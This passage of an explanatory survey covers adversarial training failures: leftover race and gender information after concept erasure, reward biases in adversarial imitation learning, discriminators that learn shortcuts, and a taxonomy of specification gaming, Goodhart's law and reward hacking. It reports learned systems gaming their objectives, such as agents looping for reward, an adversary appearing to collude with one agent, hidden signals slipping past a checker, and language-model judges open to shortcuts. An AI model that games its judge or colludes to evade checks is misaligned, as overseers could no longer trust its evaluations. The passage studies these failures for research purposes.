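Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but hardly any about gender. Overfitting doesn't explain the information that remained. When Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on 90% of the adversary's own training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, accuracy was 58% to 64%.

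Strengthening the adversary helped in some cases and hurt in others. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised $\lambda$ to as much as 5, and trained several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task and 54.1% for gender, but two adversaries raised it to 57.4% for race. No larger adversary improved on the original for race. With 5,000 hidden units, accuracy for age rose to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. At a $\lambda$ of 5, the sentiment classifier learned nothing, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be trained.

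They also changed the proportions of each race among positive and negative tweets, so that keeping information about race helped the encoder with its main task of predicting sentiment. The fresh classifier then predicted race with 60.6% accuracy after standard adversarial training and 58.6% with five adversaries. All the larger adversaries left more information about race in the encoding than the standard one did.

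### Why an identical classifier did better

The fresh classifier had the same architecture as the adversary, so the adversary's failure can't be due to a lack of capacity. One difference is that the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while the fresh classifier trains on fixed encodings.

Suppose, as an extreme example that is not from the paper, that one number in the encoding is 1 for one group of authors and 0 for the other. Once the adversary has learned this, the encoder can raise the adversary's loss by swapping the two values. The adversary is then wrong about every tweet until it relearns the code, and the encoder swaps the values again. Averaged over the cycle, the adversary may be right half the time, although anyone who froze the encoder at any moment could predict the attribute perfectly. The generator that moved around a ring of clusters went through the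 same kind of cycle.

The reversed gradient rewards the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong, even if the encoding still contains information about the attribute. A classifier that is always wrong about a two-valued attribute is as informative as one that is always right, so Elazar and Goldberg also count accuracy below 50% as a leak.

They did not test how far such cycling explains their results, but they tried restarting the adversary at intervals and training it for a while before letting its gradient reach the encoder. Neither worked better than making the adversary larger, giving it more weight, or using several at once, so an out-of-date adversary is probably not the whole explanation. Some of the leak seems to come from rare words, which may not appear often enough in training for the encoder to learn to remove their association with one group.

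With balanced data, nothing in the objective rewards the encoder for keeping information about race. In CycleGAN, by contrast, the cycle-consistency loss directly rewards a hidden signal. The information about race that remained in the balanced encodings may therefore be something training failed to remove, rather than a code that training developed.

### An attribute stored in two bits

Even an adversary trained to its optimum can fail if the attribute is in a form it can't use. Suppose an encoding consists of two independent bits, $b_1$ and $b_2$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the protected attribute is their exclusive-or, $b_1 \oplus b_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The main task needs both bits, so the encoder can't drop either.

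A linear adversary calculates a score $w_1 b_1 + w_2 b_2 + k$ from a two-bit encoding $(b_1, b_2)$ and converts it into a probability. The attribute is 0 for the encodings (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 for (0,1) and (1,0). Both pairs have the same average, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so the average score is the same for both values of the attribute, whatever the weights. Because the usual cross-entropy loss is convex in the score, spreading scores around their average can only increase the expected loss. The loss is therefore lowest when both weights are zero and the adversary outputs 1/2 every time, which gives 50% accuracy. Zero weights also pass no gradient back to the encoder, so the adversarial term does nothing to remove the attribute.

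(A linear rule chosen for accuracy instead of this loss could get three of the four cases right, for example by predicting 1 whenever at least one bit is 1.)

A small non-linear network solves the problem completely. Two hidden units are enough to calculate

$$\max(0,\, b_1 + b_2) - 2\max(0,\, b_1 + b_2 - 1)$$

which is 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 again for (1,1). Accuracy is 100%.

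The example extends to any number of bits. If the attribute is 1 when an odd number of $n$ random bits are 1, any $n-1$ of them reveal nothing about it, so a classifier that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing.

### A lower bound on the information

The mutual information $I(A;R)$ is the number of bits that an encoding $R$ provides about an attribute $A$. Let $q(A|R)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct value of the attribute, and $p(A|R)$ the true probability of that value given the encoding. Then

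$$I(A;R) = \underbrace{H(A) - \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(A|R)]}_{\text{what the classifier finds}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[KL(p(A|R)\,\|\,q(A|R))\big]}_{\text{what it misses}}$$

The second part is never negative, so the first is a lower bound on the information present. A classifier that beats guessing proves that the attribute is in the encoding. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the bound is zero or less, but the encoding can still contain up to $H(A)$ of information about the attribute. For the two bits, $H(A)$ and the linear adversary's loss are both 1 bit, so the bound is zero and the adversary misses the full bit. A finite discriminator that accepts a generator with little variety similarly underestimates the difference between the generated and real distributions.

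For the tweets, the fresh classifier's accuracy of 56.0% implies at least

$$1 + 0.56\log_2 0.56 + 0.44\log_2 0.44 \approx 0.01 \text{ bits}$$

of information about race per tweet. This is a small average, but some authors were much more exposed than others. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment with ten fresh classifiers. At least nine of them agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of these, or 82%.

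### A guarantee against every linear classifier

One reply is to give up on adversaries and prove that a whole class of classifiers must fail. *LEACE* (2023) does this for linear classifiers. It proves that none of them can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average encoding is the same for every value of the attribute. The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes these averages equal while changing the encodings as little as possible:

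$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\, (x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $x$ is an encoding. The matrix $W$ rescales the encodings so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation.

The paper tests LEACE on short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model. After LEACE was applied, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy for profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The theorem also covers linear classifiers nobody has trained, so it is much stronger evidence than one adversary's failure.

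LEACE offers no protection in the two-bit example, however, because the averages there are already equal. $P$ is therefore zero, and LEACE returns the encoding unchanged, with the attribute still fully recoverable. *LEACE* acknowledges this limitation and leaves open whether gradient descent would get around a linear constraint by storing attributes in non-linear form. It conjectures that no practical edit can protect against non-linear classifiers in general without damaging the encoding, unless the data-generating process is known in detail. In the worst case, the encoding could store the attribute in encrypted form.

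### Recovering erased attributes

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between linear and non-linear classifiers after applying LEACE to encodings of celebrity photographs from four image models. It uses AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random picture with the attribute higher than a random picture without it, so 0.5 is chance. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires. On new pictures, linear classifiers scored 0.538 to 0.554, because the averages were no longer exactly equal. A small non-linear network scored 0.863 to 0.903.

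*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. Adversarial training also leaves information behind. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), even logistic regression recovered considerable information about the protected attributes after adversarial training, though less than without the adversary.

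Some researchers have extended linear erasure with kernels, functions that implicitly map each encoding into a space with many more dimensions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops linear classifiers in the new space, but another classifier can still use a non-linear pattern there. They trained several non-linear classifiers on each erased encoding and reported the highest accuracy. When the encodings came from a version of BERT adapted to the main task, the best earlier method still let a classifier predict race or gender with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, including on tweets from the collection that Elazar and Goldberg used.

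Their own method, Obliviator, brought accuracy close to chance. It minimises a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels and unlimited data, is zero only if the encoding and the attribute are independent. If they were independent, no classifier given only the encoding could predict the attribute better than by guessing. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also reports near-random accuracy, and the attribute becomes harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions of the encoding.

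Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine a similar penalty with an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input. Their decoder receives the attribute separately, much like the extra channel that Chu and colleagues proposed for CycleGAN, so the encoding doesn't need to contain it. On BERT's encodings of the biographies, gender could be predicted with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, and profession with about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the better version of Obliviator reached 61% for profession.

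Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and true independence would together remove the attribute and nothing else, if the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. They do not prove that training on finite data achieves either condition. Their near-chance results therefore show only that particular classifiers failed to recover the attribute, although these classifiers are stronger and more varied than a single adversary.

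Even making the encoding truly independent of the attribute would not always hide it, because a classifier may have other information. In an example from He and colleagues, the attribute and the main-task label are independent fair bits, and the encoding is their exclusive-or. The encoding alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but anyone who also has the label can work out the attribute exactly.

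They found a less extreme case in chest X-rays. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the protected attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Across all patients, the encoding seemed to add nothing to the diagnosis, because the best classifier with only the encoding scored 0.804, while the diagnosis alone gives 0.886. LEACE also lowered a linear classifier's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. When He and colleagues equalised the averages within each diagnosis instead, that score recovered to 0.865, but the tube was about as easy to detect as after LEACE, at 0.767.

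## Agents that satisfy an adversary without doing the task

Adversaries can also train agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe their situation and choose an action, such as the controller of a simulated robot. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to collect as much reward as possible, but it's hard to write down a reward for picking up a block the way a person would. Developers can instead record an expert doing the task, train a discriminator to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and use its output as the reward. The agent can then collect a large reward by going round in circles, or hardly any for doing the task well if some irrelevant detail distinguishes it from the expert.

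### Imitation with a discriminator

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. But small errors lead the agent into situations the expert never met, where its predictions are worse, and the errors compound. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed letting the agent act and comparing whole runs. Their method is known as GAIL. Its discriminator receives a state $s$ and an action $a$ and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from the expert. (Their own formulas reverse the labels, but the reward is the same.)

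A GAN's generator receives a gradient that passes through the discriminator. An agent's actions first pass through a simulator, so GAIL gives the agent a reward at each step and leaves reinforcement learning to work out which actions raise it:

$$r(s,a) = -\log(1 - D(s,a))$$

With an ideal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures. An occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$ records how often an agent meets each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Matching photographs to maps left many translations open, but each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one way of acting:

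$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}$$

An agent that matches the distribution therefore also does the right thing in each situation it meets.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the simulated humanoid task, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never got past 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher.

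### Paid by the step

The theory behind GAIL assumes runs that never end, but many real runs do, because the robot falls over or reaches its goal. Common implementations give zero reward after that. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this zero can bias the agent toward longer or shorter runs. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so every extra step adds to the total, whatever the expert did. Another common reward, $\log D$, is never positive, so every extra step lowers the total and the agent can gain by ending the run early.

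Suppose that a reward received $t$ steps from now counts for $0.99^t$ of its value, a standard discount. An agent imitates the expert well, finishes in 20 steps and has $D = 0.9$ throughout. It earns $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$ per step, or in total

$$2.30 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 41.9$$

An agent that loops forever at $D = 0.5$ earns only 0.69 per step, but its total is

$$\frac{0.69}{1 - 0.99} \approx 69.3$$

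The loop overtakes the good run after 93 steps.

The reward $\log D$ creates the opposite problem. If the expert walks for 1,000 steps and the agent copies it at $D = 0.9$, the agent's total is about −105. If the agent throws itself to the ground on its first step, at $D = 0.001$, its total is about −6.9. Falling gets a higher total than walking, even though the discriminator assigns only a 0.1% probability that the fall came from the expert.

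One might expect the discriminator to learn that the expert never loops. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a small example in which this doesn't help. The expert goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal. The agent goes to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives the step back a $D$ of 0, so it earns nothing. But the step from start to midpoint makes up half of both agents' actions, so it gets a $D$ of 1/2 and a reward of 0.69 each time. The last step gets a $D$ of 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. With the discount, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. (The paper uses base-10 logarithms for these rewards, which doesn't change the comparison.)

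A further calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how far this could go. Suppose the agent turns back at the midpoint with probability $q$. As finishing becomes rarer, the ideal discriminator's estimate for the last step rises to $1/(2-q)$, and the reward for finishing rises to $\log\frac{2-q}{1-q}$. Finishing is as good as turning back only when this reward reaches

$$\frac{0.99 \log 2}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 34.5$$

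which requires $1 - q \approx 10^{-15}$. So the agent would loop practically forever even against a discriminator that makes no mistakes.

The same bias can make an agent look as though it has learned from an expert. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward includes a bonus for every step it stays up. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5. The agent received a reward of 0.69 per step and no information about the expert, yet it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

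The positive reward, $-\log(1-D)$, failed on tasks where the agent should finish quickly. A simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, the agent trained on this reward completely failed to imitate them.

### Giving the end of a run its own reward

A third reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative, but this alone doesn't remove the bias. Early in training, the agent is clumsy and the discriminator easily identifies it, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the run instead of imitating the expert.

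Kostrikov and colleagues therefore let the discriminator evaluate the end itself. A finished run enters an artificial end state and stays there. They mark this state with an extra input set to one and set all other inputs to zero. If $s_a$ is the end state, the return from the last real step becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_a)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. In practice, calculating this sum directly made training less stable, so their agent learns the value of the end state step by step, as it does for any other state.

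In the example with 20 steps, suppose the discriminator gives the end state a $D$ of 0.5. An agent that finishes the task then keeps earning 0.69 per step, which adds $0.99^{20} \times 69.3 \approx 56.7$. Its total of 98.6 exceeds the 69.3 for looping. For the walker, whose expert never falls, the end state might have a $D$ of 0.001. Under $\log D$, the penalty for falling is then about 691 instead of 6.9.

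With this method, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. The algorithm as listed uses the reward that can be positive or negative, so the end state may not fully explain this result. The researchers also tested that reward with and without learned end states, and concluded that it too requires them.

### Discriminators that recognise the scene

In the looping example, the agent exploits a badly built reward. In other cases, the discriminator finds a shortcut that doesn't benefit the agent. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robot arms that learn from 64-by-64-pixel camera images. They collected 100 human demonstrations per task. The true score, which the imitating agents never received in training, was one point for each step on which the task was solved, up to 200.

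Lifting a red block was fairly easy to learn. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the table, ordinary adversarial imitation failed. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the agent by any other starting arrangement.

The agent can't change this, because it doesn't choose where the blocks start. A GAN's generator, by contrast, could copy an irrelevant detail, because it controls every pixel that its discriminator receives. If the discriminator gives every frame a probability close to 1 of coming from the agent, then the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is close to zero for good and bad actions alike. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, since the differences in behaviour shrink and irrelevant details become the best way to tell the agent from the expert. This discriminator had enough capacity to memorise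 its small set of examples, whereas the discriminator in mode collapse had too little to detect what was missing.

Żołna and colleagues confirmed the explanation in two ways. They started the agent's training runs with block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that position no longer identified the expert, and the agent did much better. They also tested the ordinary discriminator on 25 newly recorded demonstrations. Its estimates approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but were below 0.5 for the new ones, which it classified as the agent's work.

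Ordinary regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely, can't solve this. The discriminator needs the red block's position to reward lifting it, so we can't simply make it ignore positions. An earlier method for imitation across camera angles tried to remove the viewpoint from the discriminator's features with a reversed gradient, like the encoders that were supposed to hide race and gender. Żołna and colleagues found that this method did not adequately prevent shortcuts in their tasks.

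Their own method, TRAIL, compares frames that show no task behaviour. In the first ten frames of a run, neither the person nor the agent has done much, so a discriminator that can tell these frames apart must be using something irrelevant. Let $G(s_E, s_A)$ be the usual discriminator objective on expert frames $s_E$ and agent frames $s_A$, and let $\hat{s}_E$ and $\hat{s}_A$ be the early frames. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

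$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A) \geq \tfrac12\big]\; G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A)$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half the early frames correctly and 0 otherwise. Training makes the discriminator unlearn whatever it uses to tell these frames apart, so no one has to list the irrelevant details.

TRAIL also stops a run once the discriminator's score has stayed above the run's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still use it to recognise the expert. The baseline in the following table also uses this early stopping, so the two methods differ only in how they treat early frames. The figures are approximate best scores from the first 12 hours of training. Data augmentation means randomly changing the images, for example by cropping them or altering their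 brightness.

| Task | Data augmentation | Baseline with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the block | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift the block | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | No | 5 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL scores six times as high as the baseline, but only if the images are augmented. Without augmentation, both methods fail, so the early frames evidently don't expose every shortcut.

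TRAIL also succeeded when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, a change meant to mimic wear on a real robot. Frames from an agent moving at random worked about as well as early frames. One to 20 early frames gave good results, but performance declined with more, presumably because later frames begin to show the task. The method requires designers to find frames that differ only in irrelevant ways, which Żołna and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult or impossible in tasks where irrelevant features change over time.

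The researchers also trained agents with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame, to measure how much a useless discriminator lowers performance. On the simple task, these agents still reached about half of TRAIL's score, probably because they learned from the demonstrations themselves, which the researchers had mixed into the agents' stored experience. With the extra blocks, the agents scored less than 5.

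### An adversary that seemed to favour one agent

An adversary can also set the tasks instead of judging the behaviour. Training an agent only on random mazes leaves it unprepared for difficult ones. An adversary rewarded for making the agent fail doesn't help either, since it can simply wall off the goal. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed using two agents. The protagonist is the one they want to train, and the antagonist provides a comparison. If $\theta$ describes the environment and $U^\theta$ is an agent's total reward in it, the adversary's reward is the estimated regret

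$$U^{\theta}(\text{antagonist}) - U^{\theta}(\text{protagonist})$$

In a method called PAIRED, the adversary gains nothing from an impossible maze because both agents get the same score. It gains most from tasks that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, and these should become harder as the protagonist improves. Protagonists trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a more difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained with an adversary rewarded only when the agent failed solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

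Dharna and colleagues describe a less successful attempt by the same researchers, in which the adversary could change the resistance of a simulated robot's joint while an agent was moving. Training did not work. The adversary appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and to make the task easier for the antagonist. This raises the estimated regret even if the two agents are equally skilled, because they no longer face the same test.

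Nobody established how the adversary told the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two may have begun to move differently, so the robot's current position revealed which agent was in control. The antagonist might have learned to return to positions the adversary could recognise. This could not happen in the maze experiments, because the adversary finished building the maze before either agent moved.

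The adversary's ability to act during a run can't be the whole explanation. In Dennis and colleagues' published hopper robot experiment, the adversary also applied forces to the joints at every step, and PAIRED worked. Its agents coped better with changes in mass and friction than agents trained against an adversary that only tried to make them fail. If the explanation recounted above is right, fixing the whole sequence of forces in advance and applying it to both agents should prevent the favouritism, though the agents would then get no practice against forces that respond to their movements.

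Dharna and colleagues call the behaviour collusion, but some cooperation was part of the design. The adversary and the antagonist both gain from a larger gap, much as CycleGAN's two generators share a loss. The proof that PAIRED can produce a robust protagonist assumes that the adversary and antagonist coordinate, and versions that prevented this did worse on the mazes. The designers did not, however, intend unequal treatment of the agents.

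The regret can also stay high when both agents face the same task. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes PAIRED on a car-racing game, where the adversary defines each track by placing 12 points. Early in training, the adversary found tracks that exploited the protagonist's weaknesses, and the protagonist never recovered. After five million steps, it still could not drive simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, which had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. Since the gap between the two agents was already large, the adversary had little reason to change the tracks. The paper suggests having the protagonist copy the antagonist's driving, because by construction the antagonist can solve the task.

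### Discriminator rewards for language models

Adversarial imitation has recently returned as a way to train language models after their initial training on text. A common alternative is a fixed reward model, which is trained once to score outputs. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) explains that a language model can drift during training away from the outputs its reward model learned from, so several methods keep training the two together. In the paper's own method, the only reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is a reference answer rather than the model's own. The model receives no examples of reasoning during this stage. In RARO, a related method from 2025, a single model both writes answers and distinguishes them from the reference answers.

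Other developers combine the discriminator with an independent check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards answers for being verifiably correct and for resembling human demonstrations. The correctness check limits what a model can gain by merely sounding human, and the discriminator rewards qualities that nobody specified in advance.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses a discriminator to discourage gaming in a model trained to accompany a person with chords. The model could get a high task reward from unrealistic chord sequences, so the paper adds GAIL's adversarial reward, $-\log(1-D)$, which is low for such sequences. Realistic sequences that don't suit the task still get a low task reward. The adversarial reward changes as the discriminator is updated, which destabilised training. The developers therefore update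 the discriminator in two phases and adapt the updates to the recent average of the adversarial reward.

This is the same positive formula that kept the robot arm from finishing, but here it applies to a whole sequence, so extra steps don't automatically earn more. Nor do they with a judge that scores complete answers. Methods that reward each step of a model's reasoning could bring back the bias toward extra steps if they add up the rewards and let the model decide when to stop.

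A judge of answers could also learn shortcuts like those the robot discriminators learned. If reference answers are shorter than the model's or laid out differently, the judge could recognise them without evaluating the reasoning. The model controls its whole answer, though, so it could copy the layout and would be rewarded for doing so. The judge could also memorise the reference answers, which would be harder to deal with. Developers could test for this as Żołna and colleagues did, by checking whether the judge still recognises reference answers it has never trained on.

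## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of these failures involves a judge, meaning the network or formula that supplies the training signal or the score.

| Case | Intended task | Literal objective | Solution found | What the judge did not detect | Test that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden signal | Turn an aerial photograph into its map | Realistic maps that a second network can turn back into the photographs | A faint pattern that encodes the photograph | The pattern | Adding slight noise to the map |
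| False tumours | Turn one kind of brain scan into another | Outputs distributed like the target scans | Adding or removing tumours | Whether the patient has a tumour | Varying the share of tumours in the target data |
| Exchanged classes | Turn each image into its counterpart | Realistic outputs and a perfect round trip | A consistent swap, such as 2 for 6 | Which output belongs to which input | Translating digits into digits |
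| Missing variety | Reproduce the whole data distribution | Outputs that pass a finite discriminator | A limited range of realistic images | What is absent | Looking for duplicates |
| Droplets | Realistic faces from normalised feature maps | Realistic still images | A spike that rescales a whole map | Possibly the droplet | Removing the normalisation |
| Sticking textures | Hair that moves with the head | Realistic still images | Detail fixed to pixel positions | Motion | Averaging similar images |
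| High scores | Realistic, varied images | A good Inception Score or FID | Unrecognisable images, or the right share of seat belts | Whatever Inception's outputs and features leave out | Looking at the images; using other features |
| Concealed attributes | Encodings without race or gender | An adversary that does no better than guessing | Encodings that still contain the attribute | The remaining information | Training a fresh classifier |
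| Endless imitation | Finish the task as the expert does | A positive reward at every step | Going round in circles | That the run should end | A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 |

### Five causes

It helps to ask what would happen with an ideal judge, one with unlimited capacity and data.

With the skewed set of brain scans, an ideal discriminator would make the result worse. The objective's best solution includes wrong diagnoses, and an ideal discriminator pushes the translator towards them more reliably than a weak one does. Imitation rewards that are always positive have the same defect.

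Even an ideal discriminator would not prevent a generator from swapping classes, because the faithful translation and the swap both have zero loss. It would not prevent sticking textures either, since it evaluates only still images.

Missing variety and concealed attributes, by contrast, would mostly disappear if the discriminator or adversary were ideal. An ideal discriminator would detect that a generator's images of churches lack people, and an ideal adversary would recover race from an encoding that conceals it. The ideal objective is right in both cases, but the discriminator or adversary used in training is too weak or out of date.

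The hidden signal arises because two learners cooperate when one was supposed to constrain the other. The return translator was meant to fail whenever the map lost the content of the photograph, but it shares a loss with the translator it checks, so hiding that content in the map lowers the loss for both. The adversary that seemed to favour one of two agents is another example of such cooperation.

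Inception Score and FID are usually not used in training. In those cases, a generator that scores well without producing good images hasn't exploited the score, because the score never affected its weights. The pressure to raise the score comes from researchers who use it to choose models, or who deliberately optimise it to expose its weaknesses. When developers train on FID directly, its fixed features are too weak a test of the generator's images.

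Droplets don't fit neatly into any of the five causes. The normalisation removed information that the generator apparently needed, so the problem started in the architecture rather than the loss. Either the discriminator was also too weak to detect the droplets, or it detected them and gradient descent failed to find a way to remove them.

Several other cases have two causes. The hidden signal requires both translators trained to work together and a discriminator that misses faint texture. False tumours come from skewed data, but they persist despite the requirement to reconstruct the original image because a hidden signal can store the original content. In imitation learning, rewarding an agent for each step can make the wrong behaviour optimal, and a discriminator that memorises the blocks' positions is a poor approximation of the ideal one.

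### Is it all specification gaming?

Nearly every row of the table fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition. But Krakovna applies a narrower standard to the public list of examples she curates, where an entry must clearly be a hack and not just a surprising behaviour or a poor solution. CycleGAN's hidden signal is on the list.

The boat-racing agent that Dharna and colleagues describe in the game CoastRunners would easily count as a hack. It circled a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. A generator that keeps moving round a ring of clusters would not count, because it never settles on a low loss. Encodings that retain race when the data are balanced would not count either, because the encoder was not rewarded for keeping it. The permuted digits are harder to classify. They satisfy every term of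 the loss, but "hack" suggests an advantage over the correct solution, and they had none.

Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the objective from flaws in the environment, where the objective may be right but the system gets round an intended limit. How they classify a case can depend on how the researchers fixed it. In one StarCraft experiment, agents learned to leave the area where the learning program controlled them. The game's own competent AI then took over their units and won the reward for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the rules at the edge of the area, so Dharna and colleagues count it as a flaw in the environment. They would have counted it as a flaw in the objective if the researchers had penalised the handover instead. By that rule, droplets are a flaw in the environment, because Nvidia's researchers removed them by changing the normalisation.

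Their collection places CycleGAN right after the robot adversary and introduces it as another case of collusion. The comparison is right about the incentives but has limits. Dharna and colleagues warn that collaboration can become collusion if agents can identify each other, but CycleGAN's translators don't need to do so. The translators also share a single objective, so one could equally call them two halves of one network whose middle layer looks like a map. The term "collusion" makes sense only because the designers expected one half to check the other.

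Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers usually assume the learner cannot affect its own task specification. This assumption is false for any GAN, because the discriminator trains on the generator's outputs. That normally works against the generator, since the discriminator learns to reject whatever the generator has been producing. CycleGAN's return translator also trains on the generator's outputs, but it helps the generator by getting better at reconstructing the original images from them.

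Another objection is that words such as "cheat" and "sneak" attribute intent to gradient descent. Dharna and colleagues put "hide" in quotation marks in their heading on CycleGAN, though not consistently in the text. They also describe agents that collected points in a dungeon game instead of progressing, and say the agents did not know this was undesirable. The objection is correct about motives, but the cases still count as specification gaming, because the definition mentions only the objective and the outcome. The objection matters more for prediction, because someone who thinks the network wants to deceive may expect it to find another hiding place whenever one is closed. Gradient descent will find one only if a series of small changes leads there and each change lowers the loss.

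Specification gaming also differs from goal misgeneralisation, which Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, 2022) describe as competently pursuing the wrong goal after training with a correct specification. In their example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that used the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it lost reward by doing so. None of the cases in the table is a clear example of goal misgeneralisation. Most went wrong during training, before conditions changed.

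### Four variants of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the real goal.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, $M = G + \varepsilon$, so selecting for a high $M$ also selects for a high $\varepsilon$. Only an exact proxy avoids this entirely. If $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, a candidate's expected $G$ is only half its $M$. Choosing the best of several trained models by FID also selects for noise. This noise is mostly the mismatch between FID and image quality, since repeating the measurement with new random images barely changes FID.

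The extremal variant occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Inception's labels are informative about photographs but not about pixels that someone adjusted until the Inception Score passed 900. The tumour case also fits, because making the outputs more like the target scans improves the translation at first, but once the translation is faithful, the only way to match the target better is to change diagnoses.

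In the causal variant, someone intervenes on the proxy without affecting the goal. The noise pattern that lowered FID when added to every image is a pure example. The seat belt case is less clear. FID depends on image quality but also on how many seat belts the portraits contain. If researchers only select existing portraits so that the right share have seat belts, this is a worse form of the regressional variant under Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. It becomes causal if training makes the generator add seat belts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the label more loosely. In its example, a reward model gives long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting by score yields longer answers that are no better.

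The adversarial variant requires an agent with goals of its own. One subtype is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. CycleGAN's hidden signal is the closest case, because the cycle-consistency loss acts as an incentive and the generator raises its reward in a way the designers didn't consider. But the cobra breeders wanted money before the bounty existed, whereas a generator has no goal apart from its loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes adversarial effects as unlikely in its language models because they weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy. CycleGAN's networks were far less capable, yet they produced something similar because training also adapted the proxy to them.

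The case of exchanged classes doesn't fit any variant. The loss never distinguished the correct pairing from the swapped one, so there was no relationship between the loss and the correct pairing for optimisation to break.

### Reward hacking as a formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy. A policy $\pi$ is an agent's way of choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward. A proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

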